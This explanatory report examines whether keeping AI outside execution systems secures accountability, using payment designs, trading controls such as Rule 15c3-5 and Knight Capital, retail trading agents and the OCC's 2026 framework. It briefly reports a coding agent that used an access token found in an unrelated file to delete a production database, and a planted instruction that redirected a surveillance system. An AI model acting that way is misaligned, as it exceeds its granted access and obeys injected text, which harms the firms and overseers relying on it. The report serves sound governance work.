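# AI containment and accountability: is it enough to keep AI outside the systems that execute?

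## What it means to contain an AI system, and where advice ends and execution begins

AI containment means limiting what an AI system can reach or change, whatever the system tries to do. Security engineers used the same idea on untrusted software long before applying it to AI. Containment has become more pressing with the spread of AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to plan and carry out several steps with limited human involvement. An agent can search a database, edit a file or make a payment. A firm that does not want an AI to take such actions can withhold the tools and let it only advise.

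Some firms and writers claim that keeping AI outside the systems that execute also settles who is accountable, meaning which identified person or organisation must explain an outcome and bear its consequences. They reason that if the AI has no technical means to act, a person is behind every payment, trade or valve movement, so accountability stays with people. The claim matters to supervisors, the public bodies that examine firms and can require changes, because a supervisor that accepted it could make this separation a baseline standard, a minimum it expects of every firm in scope before it asks about anything else. Whether the claim holds depends on which kind of containment a firm has and on exactly where its AI stops advising and execution begins.

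### Three measures with one name

Engineers use "containment" to mean confining the process an AI runs in, limiting the AI's permissions over outside systems, or limiting the damage after a failure.

Confinement usually means a sandbox, a closed computing environment from which a program cannot affect any other system. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists what an agent might reach, starting with sandboxed tools, then the organisation's internal systems and external services. Confinement can also limit the data an AI system receives. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed the head of a national government's digital platform, whose team masks personal data so that it never reaches the language model.

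Permission limits restrict what an AI's accounts can do on other systems, wherever the AI itself runs. For example, an account may be able to read a customer database but not alter it. Security staff call it "least privilege" when each account gets only the access its task needs. The analyst firm IDC (2026) recommends building in least-privilege permissions from the start, and separately lists "automated containment", which isolates a system.

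IDC seems to use "containment" to mean limiting damage. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a vendor, advises firms that cannot vouch for the controls on an AI system to suspend its authority to execute and return it to advisory-only mode. The company compares this to isolating a computer that an attacker has taken over. The interviews by Bosch and colleagues include two examples of containment after something had gone wrong. In the first, engineers had extended the autonomy of a $5 million underwater vehicle without repeating the controlled tests, and in a trial it veered off after the third obstacle and triggered its kill switch. In the second, testers at a defence company used a planted instruction to make a surveillance system talk about puppies instead of ships, and the only remedy was a full reset, which wiped everything the system had learned.

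The claim about accountability depends on limits to what the system is permitted to do. A sandboxed program with one open network connection and a valid payment token can still move money, and isolating it an hour later does not reverse the transfer.

### The execution perimeter

The execution perimeter is the boundary around the systems that can put a command into effect and the credentials those systems accept. A design has architectural separation if the AI has no technical means to issue a command inside that perimeter. Two tests show whether an AI system is inside or outside it.

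One test of containment is whether the AI system holds credentials, including any it could find. A bank's computers act on an instruction that carries a valid password, key or token, whether a person or an AI system entered it. In an incident in the AI Incident Database (2026), a coding agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete a company's production database. Agents that operate a whole computer and browser raise the same difficulty because, as IMDA notes, they can do whatever a person can do with them. If an employee has left a banking session open in the browser, the agent has the employee's credential until the session ends.

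The other test is whether the AI can write to the system of record, the database that a firm treats as the authority on what it owes, owns or has done. This catches cases that the credential test misses. Suppose an AI has no credential to send payments but can edit the supplier file. It replaces a supplier's bank account number with the wrong one, either by mistake or because someone has tampered with its inputs. A finance officer then releases a payment that looks right, and the bank sends the money to the account the AI entered.

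Ciappa (2026), in *Execution Authority as the Missing Control Surface in AI Governance*, draws the line earlier. He separates systems that generate representations from systems with authority to act, and he counts permission to read an external system as authority to act. That is reasonable for confidential data, because a leak can do harm even if nothing is altered. For payments, trades and machinery, it is more useful to draw the line at permission to make changes, because a system with read-only access changes nothing until someone or something acts on its output.

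### One payment, four designs

A manufacturer owes a supplier $50,000. The invoice arrives by email, and an AI system reads it and compares it with the purchase order and the delivery note. The firm could arrange what happens next in four ways.

(a) **Memo.** The AI writes a note recommending payment. A finance officer reads it, opens the bank's website, types in the amount and the account number, and sends the money. The AI can only read documents.

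(b) **Human release.** The AI fills in the payment instruction and places it in a queue. The officer looks at it and approves or rejects it. The officer holds the credential and controls release, the step at which a proposed action is allowed to take effect.

(c) **Rule release.** The AI fills in the same instruction, but an ordinary program checks that the supplier is on the approved list, the amount matches the purchase order, the account number has not changed in the past month and the amount is below $100,000. If all four conditions hold, the program sends the payment with its own credential.

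(d) **Direct execution.** The AI holds the payment credential and sends the instruction to the bank itself.

The memo, human-release and rule-release designs all keep the AI outside the execution perimeter. The AI holds no payment credential and cannot write to the payment ledger or the supplier file. A firm using any of the three could truthfully tell an examiner that its AI has no technical means to pay anyone. Under rule release, though, nobody judges the individual payment; a person judged a class of payments when the firm adopted the rules, perhaps a year earlier.

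The rules are worth having because they would stop a payment to an unknown supplier or to an account number that changed last week, whatever the AI wrote. AI and Blockchain Development proposed a layer of such rules outside the AI in response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. In this layer, a policy check precedes every action within a "governed perimeter".

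How much such a check catches depends on where it gets its facts. Suppose the firm adds a fifth condition, that the goods have arrived, and the program reads this from a box that the AI ticked after looking at the delivery note. If the AI misread the note, the program accepts the mistake. The instruction is well formed, the supplier is real, the amount is correct, and the firm pays $50,000 for goods that never came. The condition adds protection only if the program takes the delivery status from the warehouse's own records.

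Changing an approval threshold can also move a payment from one design to another almost unnoticed. IMDA lists a payment above a predefined amount as an example of a critical step that needs human approval. If that amount is $10,000, a person reviews a $50,000 invoice, but if it is raised to $100,000, the same software pays the invoice without human review.

### Who ought to decide, and who is able to act

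An AI system's role defines who should make a decision. In an advisory role, the AI produces a score, draft or recommendation, and someone or something else decides whether to act on it. In an executing role, its output takes effect without a further decision. The system's architecture determines who is able to act. Role and architecture often go together, so it is easy to infer one from the other. IMDA separates them by distinguishing an agent's "action-space", which depends on its tools and its permissions for using them, from its "autonomy", which depends on its instructions and on how far people are involved.

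An outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, shows how permissions can let an AI tool do more than propose actions for a person to approve. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon said that its Kiro coding tool by default asks for authorisation before taking any action, but that the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon denied that AI was the cause. In statements that The Decoder quoted, it blamed misconfigured access controls, called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said that the outage affected only one service in one of its two mainland China regions. Some employees disagreed, and one told the *Financial Times* that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". Even if Amazon is right, the lesson for containment is much the same, because misconfigured access controls can give an advisory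 tool access to the systems that execute.

Financial supervisors have mostly classified AI by role. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global association of securities regulators, issued a toolkit for its members on 25 May 2026. The toolkit is non-binding and non-prescriptive, as Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) explains, and covers everything from older machine learning to agents. A law-firm bulletin on Mondaq sets out its four levels of human involvement:

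- **Human-in-control.** The AI cannot act alone on any recommendation, and the person uses its output or ignores it at their discretion.
- **Human-in-the-loop.** The AI acts on a recommendation only if a person approves.
- **Human-on-the-loop.** The AI acts unless a person disapproves.
- **Human-out-of-the-loop.** The AI acts without human involvement.

It matters whether a person must approve an action or merely has the chance to object. If the finance officer is on holiday, a payment that needs approval waits, but one set to go out at five o'clock unless somebody objects still goes out. IOSCO also treats human oversight as one of three factors in assessing risk, along with the nature and complexity of the system and the possible consequences for clients, the firm and the market.

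Michael Hsu, then Acting Comptroller of the Currency and head of the agency that supervises US national banks, had offered a simpler scale two years earlier. *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability* (Hsu, 2024) based it on the history of electronic trading. Computers first gave traders information, then helped them do more and do it faster, and finally executed trades for them. Hsu called these phases input, co-pilot and agent, and expected AI in banking to follow the same path, with the risks of weak controls rising steeply at each step. He proposed gates between the phases, which a bank should open only after it has put proper controls in place and clearly established who is accountable. He argued for fixing the gates in advance because competition tends to overwhelm judgement once growth is under way, as he thought it had with derivatives before 2008 and with crypto before 2022. He described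 the phases as conceptual, and added that a bank may also consider whether a product faces customers or affects a critical operation.

Neither scale was designed to show where credentials are held, and the payment example shows what each leaves out. The last two columns below give the closest match on each scale.

| Design | Who holds the payment credential | Does a person judge this payment? | IOSCO level | Hsu's phase |
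|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Memo | Finance officer | Yes | Human-in-control | Input |
| (b) Human release | Finance officer | Yes | Human-in-the-loop | Co-pilot |
| (c) Rule release | Payment program | No | Human-out-of-the-loop | Agent |
| (d) Direct execution | The AI system | No | Human-out-of-the-loop | Agent |

Rule release and direct execution rank the same on both scales, although the AI is outside the perimeter in rule release and inside it in direct execution. Hsu's account of the agent phase in trading, where computers trade on instructions that programmers coded in advance, is close to rule release. Human-in-the-loop also covers both an AI that cannot make a payment and one that holds the payment credential but is instructed to ask the officer first. An examiner therefore has to ask about the architecture to learn whether a firm's AI is contained, and about the role to learn whether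 anybody made the decision.

### The accountability argument for containment

Scott Orton, chief executive of the security vendor Owl Cyber Defense, argues for containment in CyberScoop's *Contain or be contained*. He starts from the law, where safety and security certification relies on testable systems with predictable outcomes, and clear lines of accountability follow from that. AI is probabilistic, and he thinks the reason to use it is that it can find strategies beyond human comprehension. He considers it hopeless to try to give AI the right values, because there is no global agreement on what human values are. He would therefore leave the model alone and build a "deterministic fortress" around it, with few connections to other systems and strict rules and inspection at each one. He points to NIST SP 800-53, a US catalogue of security controls that already calls for boundary protection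 and control over information flows.

The full argument is that every effect the AI has on the world passes through an interface. The interface is fixed, so somebody chose what may pass, and investigators can inspect it to establish what did pass and when. They can then trace each effect to a person who either approved it or set the rule that allowed it. Erik P, an individual who also replied to the FSB, compared this to a cash machine, where several independent parties each check their own condition at the moment of withdrawal, and the record of the transaction is used afterwards to allocate liability.

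This is persuasive as an argument about tracing, because a firm that knows every route by which its AI can affect anything is far better placed to reconstruct a failure. It does not establish that a person will have exercised any judgement, and on that point the CyberScoop essay is in tension with itself, because Orton wants people out of the tactical loop. He writes that an attacker could manipulate the valves and pumps of a municipal water supply in milliseconds, and that an AI defence could isolate the affected parts of the network in seconds, while a human team might not notice for hours. An AI that does this is executing, however well its interfaces are guarded. Orton also expects that nobody will want, or be allowed, to accept liability for overriding an AI's statistically superior decision, which leaves accountability with whoever set the AI's boundaries. He asks who is liable when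 an AI running a power grid saves thousands of lives but causes immediate local deaths. The fortress does not settle that question, because the fatal command could pass through an approved interface in an approved form.

Engineers' reasons for separation have more to do with reliability than with blame. Bosch and colleagues interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including telecoms, defence, cars, banking and government. The participants agreed that a trustworthy system consistently does what it should and nothing else, but they differed on how to build one. One approach, which the researchers call containment-based trust, treats the model as untrustworthy and puts the guarantees into the architecture around it. A defence surveillance architect described a deterministic layer that holds the data, with a language model on top that only interprets it. He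 can tolerate variation in the wording as long as the underlying facts are right.

The researchers set out five levels of architectural containment:

1. **None.** The AI runs throughout the system without explicit isolation.
2. **Wrapped.** AI components have explicit interfaces but share a trust boundary with the deterministic code.
3. **Bounded.** AI components sit in specific subsystems, with validation of their outputs at the boundary.
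4. **Hybrid-separated.** A deterministic core preserves the engineered guarantees, and the AI only interprets or augments.
5. **Zero-trust.** The system never trusts the AI, and independent guardian systems check it.

The "wrapped" level needs the most attention in an examination, because an AI component inside the payment program may have a tidy interface and still share the program's token, which counts as direct execution under the credential test. The highest level is based partly on a comment from a telecoms architect, who told the researchers that AI-generated code and AI-generated guardrails must come from separate systems, for the same reason that developers should not write the only tests of their own code. The ticked delivery box in the rule-release design breaks this principle in a small way, because the same AI supplies both the proposal and the evidence for it.

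Bosch and colleagues list duplicate models, segregated data and extra infrastructure as expenses of containment. An engineering lead at a retail bank acknowledged that its controls, which include mandatory human involvement, limit what it gets from AI, but he regarded this as a deliberate trade for lower risk. The researchers propose an "alignment hypothesis" that trustworthiness depends on how well the authority a firm gives its AI matches the assurance, data controls, containment and oversight that support it. Under this hypothesis, too much authority for those supports creates danger, and too little creates friction. They say the hypothesis is untested.

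The study is good evidence that experienced engineers regard separation as a reason for trust, but it did not measure whether separated systems fail less often. It also provides little evidence about accountability, since the sample leaned towards technical staff and included few people from the legal or compliance departments that would handle that question. The model treats containment, human oversight and governance as separate dimensions, so a firm can score high on one and low on the others.

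### What an accountable person must have

Tracing an outcome to a person is of limited use if that person could not have known about it or could not have stopped it. To be accountable in more than name, a person needs knowledge, authority and the means to intervene.

The IOSCO toolkit, as Mondaq reports it, has supervisors consider whether a human overseer has the necessary capabilities and understands the system's design and limitations, and whether there is sufficient accountability for the oversight. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. IAPP's *Governing AI that actually listens* observes that nobody would hold an employee responsible for breaching limits on their authority that no one had explained. An organisation first settles what the employee may do, what is off limits, when to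 escalate and what evidence to record. IAPP wants the same for AI agents, but the list applies equally to the officer who releases their payments.

Hsu's main concern is the means to intervene. Accountability at its best, he said, "aligns responsibility with capability", because outcomes improve when the people who answer for them are most able to affect them. His example is an AI that only gave information, an Air Canada chatbot that told a customer he could book a flight and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow this, and argued that it could not be liable for what a chatbot said. A Canadian tribunal ruled for the customer. Hsu found the result intuitive but thought the arrangement unsustainable, since the airline was much less able to fix the chatbot than the company that ran the underlying model. He suggested sharing responsibility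 among the firms involved, as cloud providers and their customers already do for security.

In the human-release design, the finance officer has the authority to reject a payment and a button to do it, but she also needs to know enough to judge it. She can judge it if she has ten minutes and can open the invoice and the warehouse record. If 300 instructions arrive each morning and she approves one every four seconds, she is releasing them much as the program would, except that the approvals are in her name. IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override the system and how long they take to respond, which would expose such rushed approvals.

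Under rule release, the nearest candidate is the finance director who approved the rules. She understands them and can change them or switch the program off, but she learns of the $50,000 payment only after it has gone, if at all. The firm remains responsible in any case. According to a summary on Mondaq, IOSCO holds firms responsible for their financial products and services whether they use AI or some other technology. When the goods turn out never to have arrived, the director can reasonably be asked why nobody required the program to check the warehouse's records. She cannot explain why this particular payment seemed right, because nobody assessed it before it was sent.

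## Pre-trade controls in electronic trading and the Knight Capital loss

Since 2011, the US market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) has required stockbrokers to keep a set of checks between whatever generates an order and the exchange. It covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system, including those that let customers use their connection. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). By then, trading had reached the last of Hsu's three phases, in which computers trade by themselves.

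### The path of an order

Suppose a fund's trading program decides to buy 10,000 shares at $40 each, and the fund trades through a broker.

1. **Generation.** The program produces an order stating the stock, the quantity and the price. The broker has the same duties if a person or an AI model produces the order instead.
2. **Limit checks.** The broker's system tests whether the price and size are within pre-set limits and whether the order looks like a duplicate. It also tests whether the order would take the fund past its credit limit or the broker past its own capital limit. Other checks cover legal requirements, such as the rules on short sales, in which the seller does not own the shares.
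3. **Rejection or release.** If the order fails a check, the system blocks it. If it passes, the system sends it to the exchange under the broker's identification.
4. **Exchange.** The exchange matches the order with a seller. To get out of an unwanted purchase, the fund usually has to sell the shares again at whatever price it can get.

The credit check has to count waiting orders as well as completed trades. If the fund has a $1 million limit, has bought $500,000 of shares and has another $300,000 of orders waiting, it has $200,000 left, so the broker must reject the new $400,000 order. A check that counted only completed trades would let the order through.

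This is the rule-release design from the payment example. The fund's program can reach the exchange only through the checks. Nobody judges individual orders, so the SEC never relied on a person approving each trade.

The checks must also be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a broker cannot simply accept a customer's assurance that its software is safe. The National Law Review summarised guidance from SEC staff in 2014 that allows an exception for specific regulatory checks. A broker may assign these by contract, but only to a client that is itself a broker-dealer, is better placed to carry them out and is not trading for its own account. Brokers may also use risk tools from independent vendors. Independent control addresses the weakness of the ticked delivery box, where the AI that proposed a payment also supplied the evidence for it.

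### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a software error. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an SEC order, describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The error was in SMARS, a program that took large "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and sent them to trading venues as smaller "child" orders. SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

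In July 2012 Knight installed new code in SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check. When orders carrying the flag reached that server, they activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because the counter that would have stopped it was no longer there.

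SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders in about 45 minutes. These led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and short positions of about $3.15 billion in other stocks. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

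From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up and could not quickly tell where they came from. While SMARS was still connected to the market, the technology team tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

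Knight was not short of controls. The table shows why the ones it had did not stop the orders.

| Control Knight had | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Error checks in the customer interface and other systems ahead of SMARS | The fault arose in SMARS, after those checks |
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not cover orders received before the market opened for the opening auction, as these 212 were |
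| A $2 million limit on the account where the unmatched trades collected | Knight had not linked the account to any control that could block orders |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It showed trades only after they had happened, did not display the limits, sent no alerts and ran late when volume was high |
| Automatic shutdown when losses passed a limit | It applied only to certain strategies of one trading group |

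Knight did not check the orders that SMARS sent out. The SEC gave the example of a control that compared orders leaving the program with those entering it, which would have shown millions going out and only 212 coming in. Knight also lacked a firm-wide capital limit that would automatically block further orders, and it had not told its technology staff when to disconnect a faulty system.

The 212 customer orders were genuine, so every check between customers and SMARS could have worked and Knight would still have lost $460 million. The fault was in SMARS, which came after those checks and was conventional, deterministic code of the kind Orton would put around an AI. A firm that keeps its AI away from the exchange still depends on the program that has access, so it needs a check immediately before the exchange as well as one on the AI's output. The Knight loss is not evidence of how often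 AI systems produce bad orders.

### Why the firm was responsible for trades nobody intended

Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of its market access, so the SEC did not have to show that anyone at Knight meant to make the trades. A broker without such controls breaks the rule even if nothing goes wrong. The SEC dated Knight's violation from no later than 14 July 2011, when the rule took effect, more than a year before the loss.

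The SEC also found that Knight had acted "willfully". In US securities law, this means only that whoever has the duty knows what they are doing, even if they don't know they are breaking a rule. Knight met this standard because it knew it was sending orders to the market through SMARS with the controls it had. The SEC added violations of the short-sale rules, because many of the accidental orders were short sales that Knight had not marked as such or arranged to borrow shares for.

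Knight paid a $12 million penalty, which was under 3 per cent of its trading loss. It also accepted a censure and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and controls. The SEC (2013) announced the case as the first enforcement action under the market access rule. The order named only the company as respondent, so it penalised no executive or technician, although the SEC had traced the error to one missed server.

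### The European rule and the cancel-all function

The EU has similar rules for firms that trade by algorithm, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6. Article 15 requires pre-trade limits. According to a paraphrase by the FIX Trading Community, which maintains a messaging standard for trading, firms must use price collars that automatically block or cancel orders outside set prices, and maximum order values that keep unusually large orders out of the market. The Commission also expects post-trade controls and real-time alerts for signs of disorderly trading.

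Article 12 also requires "kill functionality", which means that in an emergency a firm must be able to immediately withdraw any or all of its unexecuted orders from every venue it is connected to. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) clarified in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm may use a combination of procedures and switches suited to its systems instead of one button connected to all of them, but that a single decision by the firm should be able to withdraw all orders at once.

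A cancel-all function would have helped Knight little unless someone had used it early, because it withdraws orders that are still waiting, and Knight's losses came from orders that had already traded. Knight would also have had to stop SMARS from sending new orders. The person with the switch needs to know when to use it, and Knight's staff spent the 45 minutes looking for the cause. RTS 6 also has articles on the controlled deployment of algorithms and on stress testing, which address the original mistake more directly. The kill function in RTS 6 works firm by firm, while the Bank of England has taken an interest in switches that would work across a whole market.

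### Retail trading agents

The brokers in these rules are professional firms with compliance departments. In 2026 several US platforms began letting ordinary customers connect AI agents that place orders. *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), an article from the consumer finance site Finder, reports that Public started on 31 March, Robinhood on 27 May, Coinbase on 11 June and SoFi in late June. Robinhood's first version was for technical users, who connected their own agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that links AI agents to outside services. In late September it offered ready-made agents, running on OpenAI or Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a user could type an instruction such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". Finder later estimated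 that about 200,000 customers had agent accounts and had traded more than $1.6 billion through them.

Sources differ on whether Robinhood's customers have to confirm trades. Roberts says users can opt for confirmation, while Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, says approvals are on by default. If a customer never opens the settings, trades would wait for approval under Robinhood's description but execute without it under Roberts's. For agents that customers connect themselves, Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. Confirmation for these agents therefore seems to depend on the customer's instructions, which are a weaker safeguard than a block in the broker's own system.

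The table combines Robinhood's pages with Finder's comparison of the platforms' disclosures.

| Service | Customer's approval | Other safeguards | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, in-app agents | Each trade, by default | Separate account, limits on trading | Customer |
| Robinhood, customer's own agent | Each trade, unless the customer tells the agent not to ask | Separate account, notification of each trade | Customer |
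| Public Agents | Each agent, before it goes live | All actions stay in one authenticated system | Customer |
| SoFi Composer | Trading rules, set in advance | Customer can test the rules on past data | Customer |
| Coinbase for Agents | None listed | Separate sub-account, caps on capital and trade size | Customer |
| Coinbase Advisor | Every action | Registered as an investment adviser | Customer |
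| Webull MCP Server | None listed | No separate account described | Customer |

The customer bears the loss whether or not they approve the trade. Even Coinbase Advisor, a registered fiduciary with a duty to act in its clients' interests, leaves customers fully responsible for their trading. Under SoFi's terms, the investor makes the ultimate decision on every trade, although in practice the investor sets rules that then run automatically. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which compensates customers when a brokerage fails and their assets are missing, does not cover an agent's bad trade.

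Separate accounts limit the damage an agent can do. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) notes that an agent at Robinhood can trade only with money the customer has moved into its dedicated account. The agent can still read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Robinhood says that an AI provider's terms govern the data passed to it.

To the customer, an agent that trades without approval is in an executing role. To the market, its order is like any other, and the broker that sends it to the exchange must still run the checks required by Rule 15c3-5. Those checks protect the broker and the market more than the customer. If the customer asks for $200 of Ford stock and the agent buys $200 of another company's stock, the order passes because it is small, affordable and correctly priced.

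Some mistakes would be easier to catch. Finder reports that in February 2026 Lobstar Wilde, a crypto trading bot built by an OpenAI employee, tried to send a stranger a small tip and instead sent its entire holdings, which it put at about $250,000. The bot was not on any of these platforms. A cap on transfer size, enforced outside the bot, would have stopped the transfer.

### What regulators and Congress have said

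The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, has not written separate rules for AI. Its 2026 oversight report says existing rules apply to generative AI as to any other technology a firm uses, according to *AI In The Crosshairs* (Young, 2026). *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (Sheppard Mullin, 2026) reports that in January, before these launches, FINRA identified the risk that agents act without meaningful human validation or beyond their authority. FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, wants firms to have people who are accountable for AI processes and look at the results, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

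It is less clear how these duties apply when the agent belongs to the customer. Robinhood says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents. On 23 June seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, sent SEC Chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about such products. According to Finder, they were concerned that platforms could sidestep investor protections by treating agents as third-party tools. They asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also raised the possibility that agents trained on similar data would all make the same trades, which limits on each customer's orders would not prevent.

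The lawmakers asked for an answer by 31 July. No public reply had been reported when Finder later compared the platforms' terms. Atkins had spoken about AI in general in March, when, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins On AI*, he called the SEC's mandate technology-neutral and warned against prescriptive mandates for every new technology. Roberts reports that legal liability for agents' trades is still unclear, and that Robinhood compares the agents' suggestions and actions to a customer asking the internet or a friend. The comparison seems weaker for agents that Robinhood offers in its own app and that can place orders themselves.

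### Tested limits, annual review and a signature

In addition to the separate control point, Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker to keep a written description of its controls, review their effectiveness at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify annually that they comply with the rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for that certification.

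Knight had a version of each, and the SEC found fault with all of them. Its first assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The written description was still missing important systems when the chief executive signed the certification in March 2012. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data for real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could send erroneous orders.

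The certificate was defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, instead of stating that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake and that the chief executive believed he was certifying compliance. Better wording would not have prevented the loss, because the reviews supporting the certification had never covered the risk. The certification is still useful because it gives a named person with the authority to get the limits fixed a reason to ask, every year, whether anyone has tested them.

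This is much stronger accountability than the retail terms provide. A broker can test its limits, block an order before it reaches the exchange and disconnect a faulty system. A Robinhood customer who has turned approvals off can set trading limits and disconnect the agent, but is notified of each trade only after it happens. Robinhood warns in its disclosures that agents' strategies may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time, and the customer assumes all the risk.

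## The US bank regulator's examination framework of November 2026

US banks have used statistical models for decades to decide who gets credit, and bank examiners check how each bank tests and controls those models. The main federal guidance on models did not cover language models and AI agents when banks began using them. In November 2026, the regulator of national banks filled part of that gap with a framework for its examiners that ranks uses of AI partly by whether the AI can act.

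### What the April guidance left out

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The OCC (2026) issued the new guidance as Bulletin 2026-13, and the Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2. The OCC withdrew several older documents at the same time, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

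The agencies said they excluded agentic AI and generative AI, which produces text, code or images, because both were "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes that passage and criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI, especially agents, by themselves.

Banks still had to control these systems despite the exclusion. The agencies thought a bank's existing risk management and governance should inform those controls, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). A bank using a language model to draft credit memos had to work from general material on subjects such as technology, cybersecurity and outside suppliers.

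Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) cites an October Reuters report that all three agencies were nonetheless questioning banks about their AI controls. State bank supervisors had published an AI framework in September. The OCC published its own on 4 November, becoming the first federal bank regulator with a framework specific to AI, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

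### What the OCC published

The framework came with Bulletin 2026-54, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). An executive order published in October 2026 introduced the term "Super Intelligence" across the federal government. The framework defines it as whatever US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of those technologies (OCC, 2026). The term therefore covers ordinary AI, such as a chatbot that tells customers when a branch opens, whereas writers on AI usually reserve "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than people.

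The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, while the April guidance still covers other models. A loan officer could therefore receive a conventional credit score covered by the April guidance and a language model's lending recommendation covered by the framework.

The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars. Human controls and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
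|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the AI may carry out | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity; human controls (in the loop or on the loop) |
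| Oversight | Who monitors the AI and who is accountable for its use | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain and recover from a failure while critical work continues | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

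None of the framework's sixteen components is devoted to separation. Limits on what an AI can reach appear in the components on purpose and cybersecurity. Under cybersecurity, the OCC suggests that a bank may count an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, meaning everything an intruder could try to exploit.

The framework creates no legal requirements or supervisory expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. If a language model gives customers wrong information about a loan, for example, the examiner treats this as a compliance risk that AI has made larger or different. The OCC also wants examiners to take account of a bank's size and complexity, and it plans to update the framework regularly.

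### Consequences, agency and oversight

The overarching principle is that a bank's "control intensity could increase" with the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse. The OCC suggests classifying each use of AI by those consequences, by "transfer of agency" and by the degree of human oversight, instead of by how sophisticated the technology is. Transfer of agency seems to mean how much deciding and acting the bank hands to the system, which is close to the difference between an advisory and an executing role.

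Keeping AI outside the systems that execute helps a bank most with transfer of agency. It does much less to limit consequences, because an applicant can lose a house as a result of an AI's mortgage advice even if the AI has no access to the lending system.

In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. The rule-release payment design has something like both: an AI that drafts and an ordinary program that pays. By the OCC's reasoning, the program could deserve more of the examiner's attention than the AI. Knight Capital's loss supports this, since the program that failed was conventional code with direct access to the exchange. A bank that told an examiner only that its AI holds no payment credential would leave out the program that pays, which is the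 riskier part.

The OCC uses two of IOSCO's terms for human oversight. It defines human-in-the-loop much as IOSCO does, but its definition of human-on-the-loop is more demanding, because it generally means active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene. A payment that goes out at five o'clock while the finance officer is on holiday would meet IOSCO's description of human-on-the-loop but not the OCC's.

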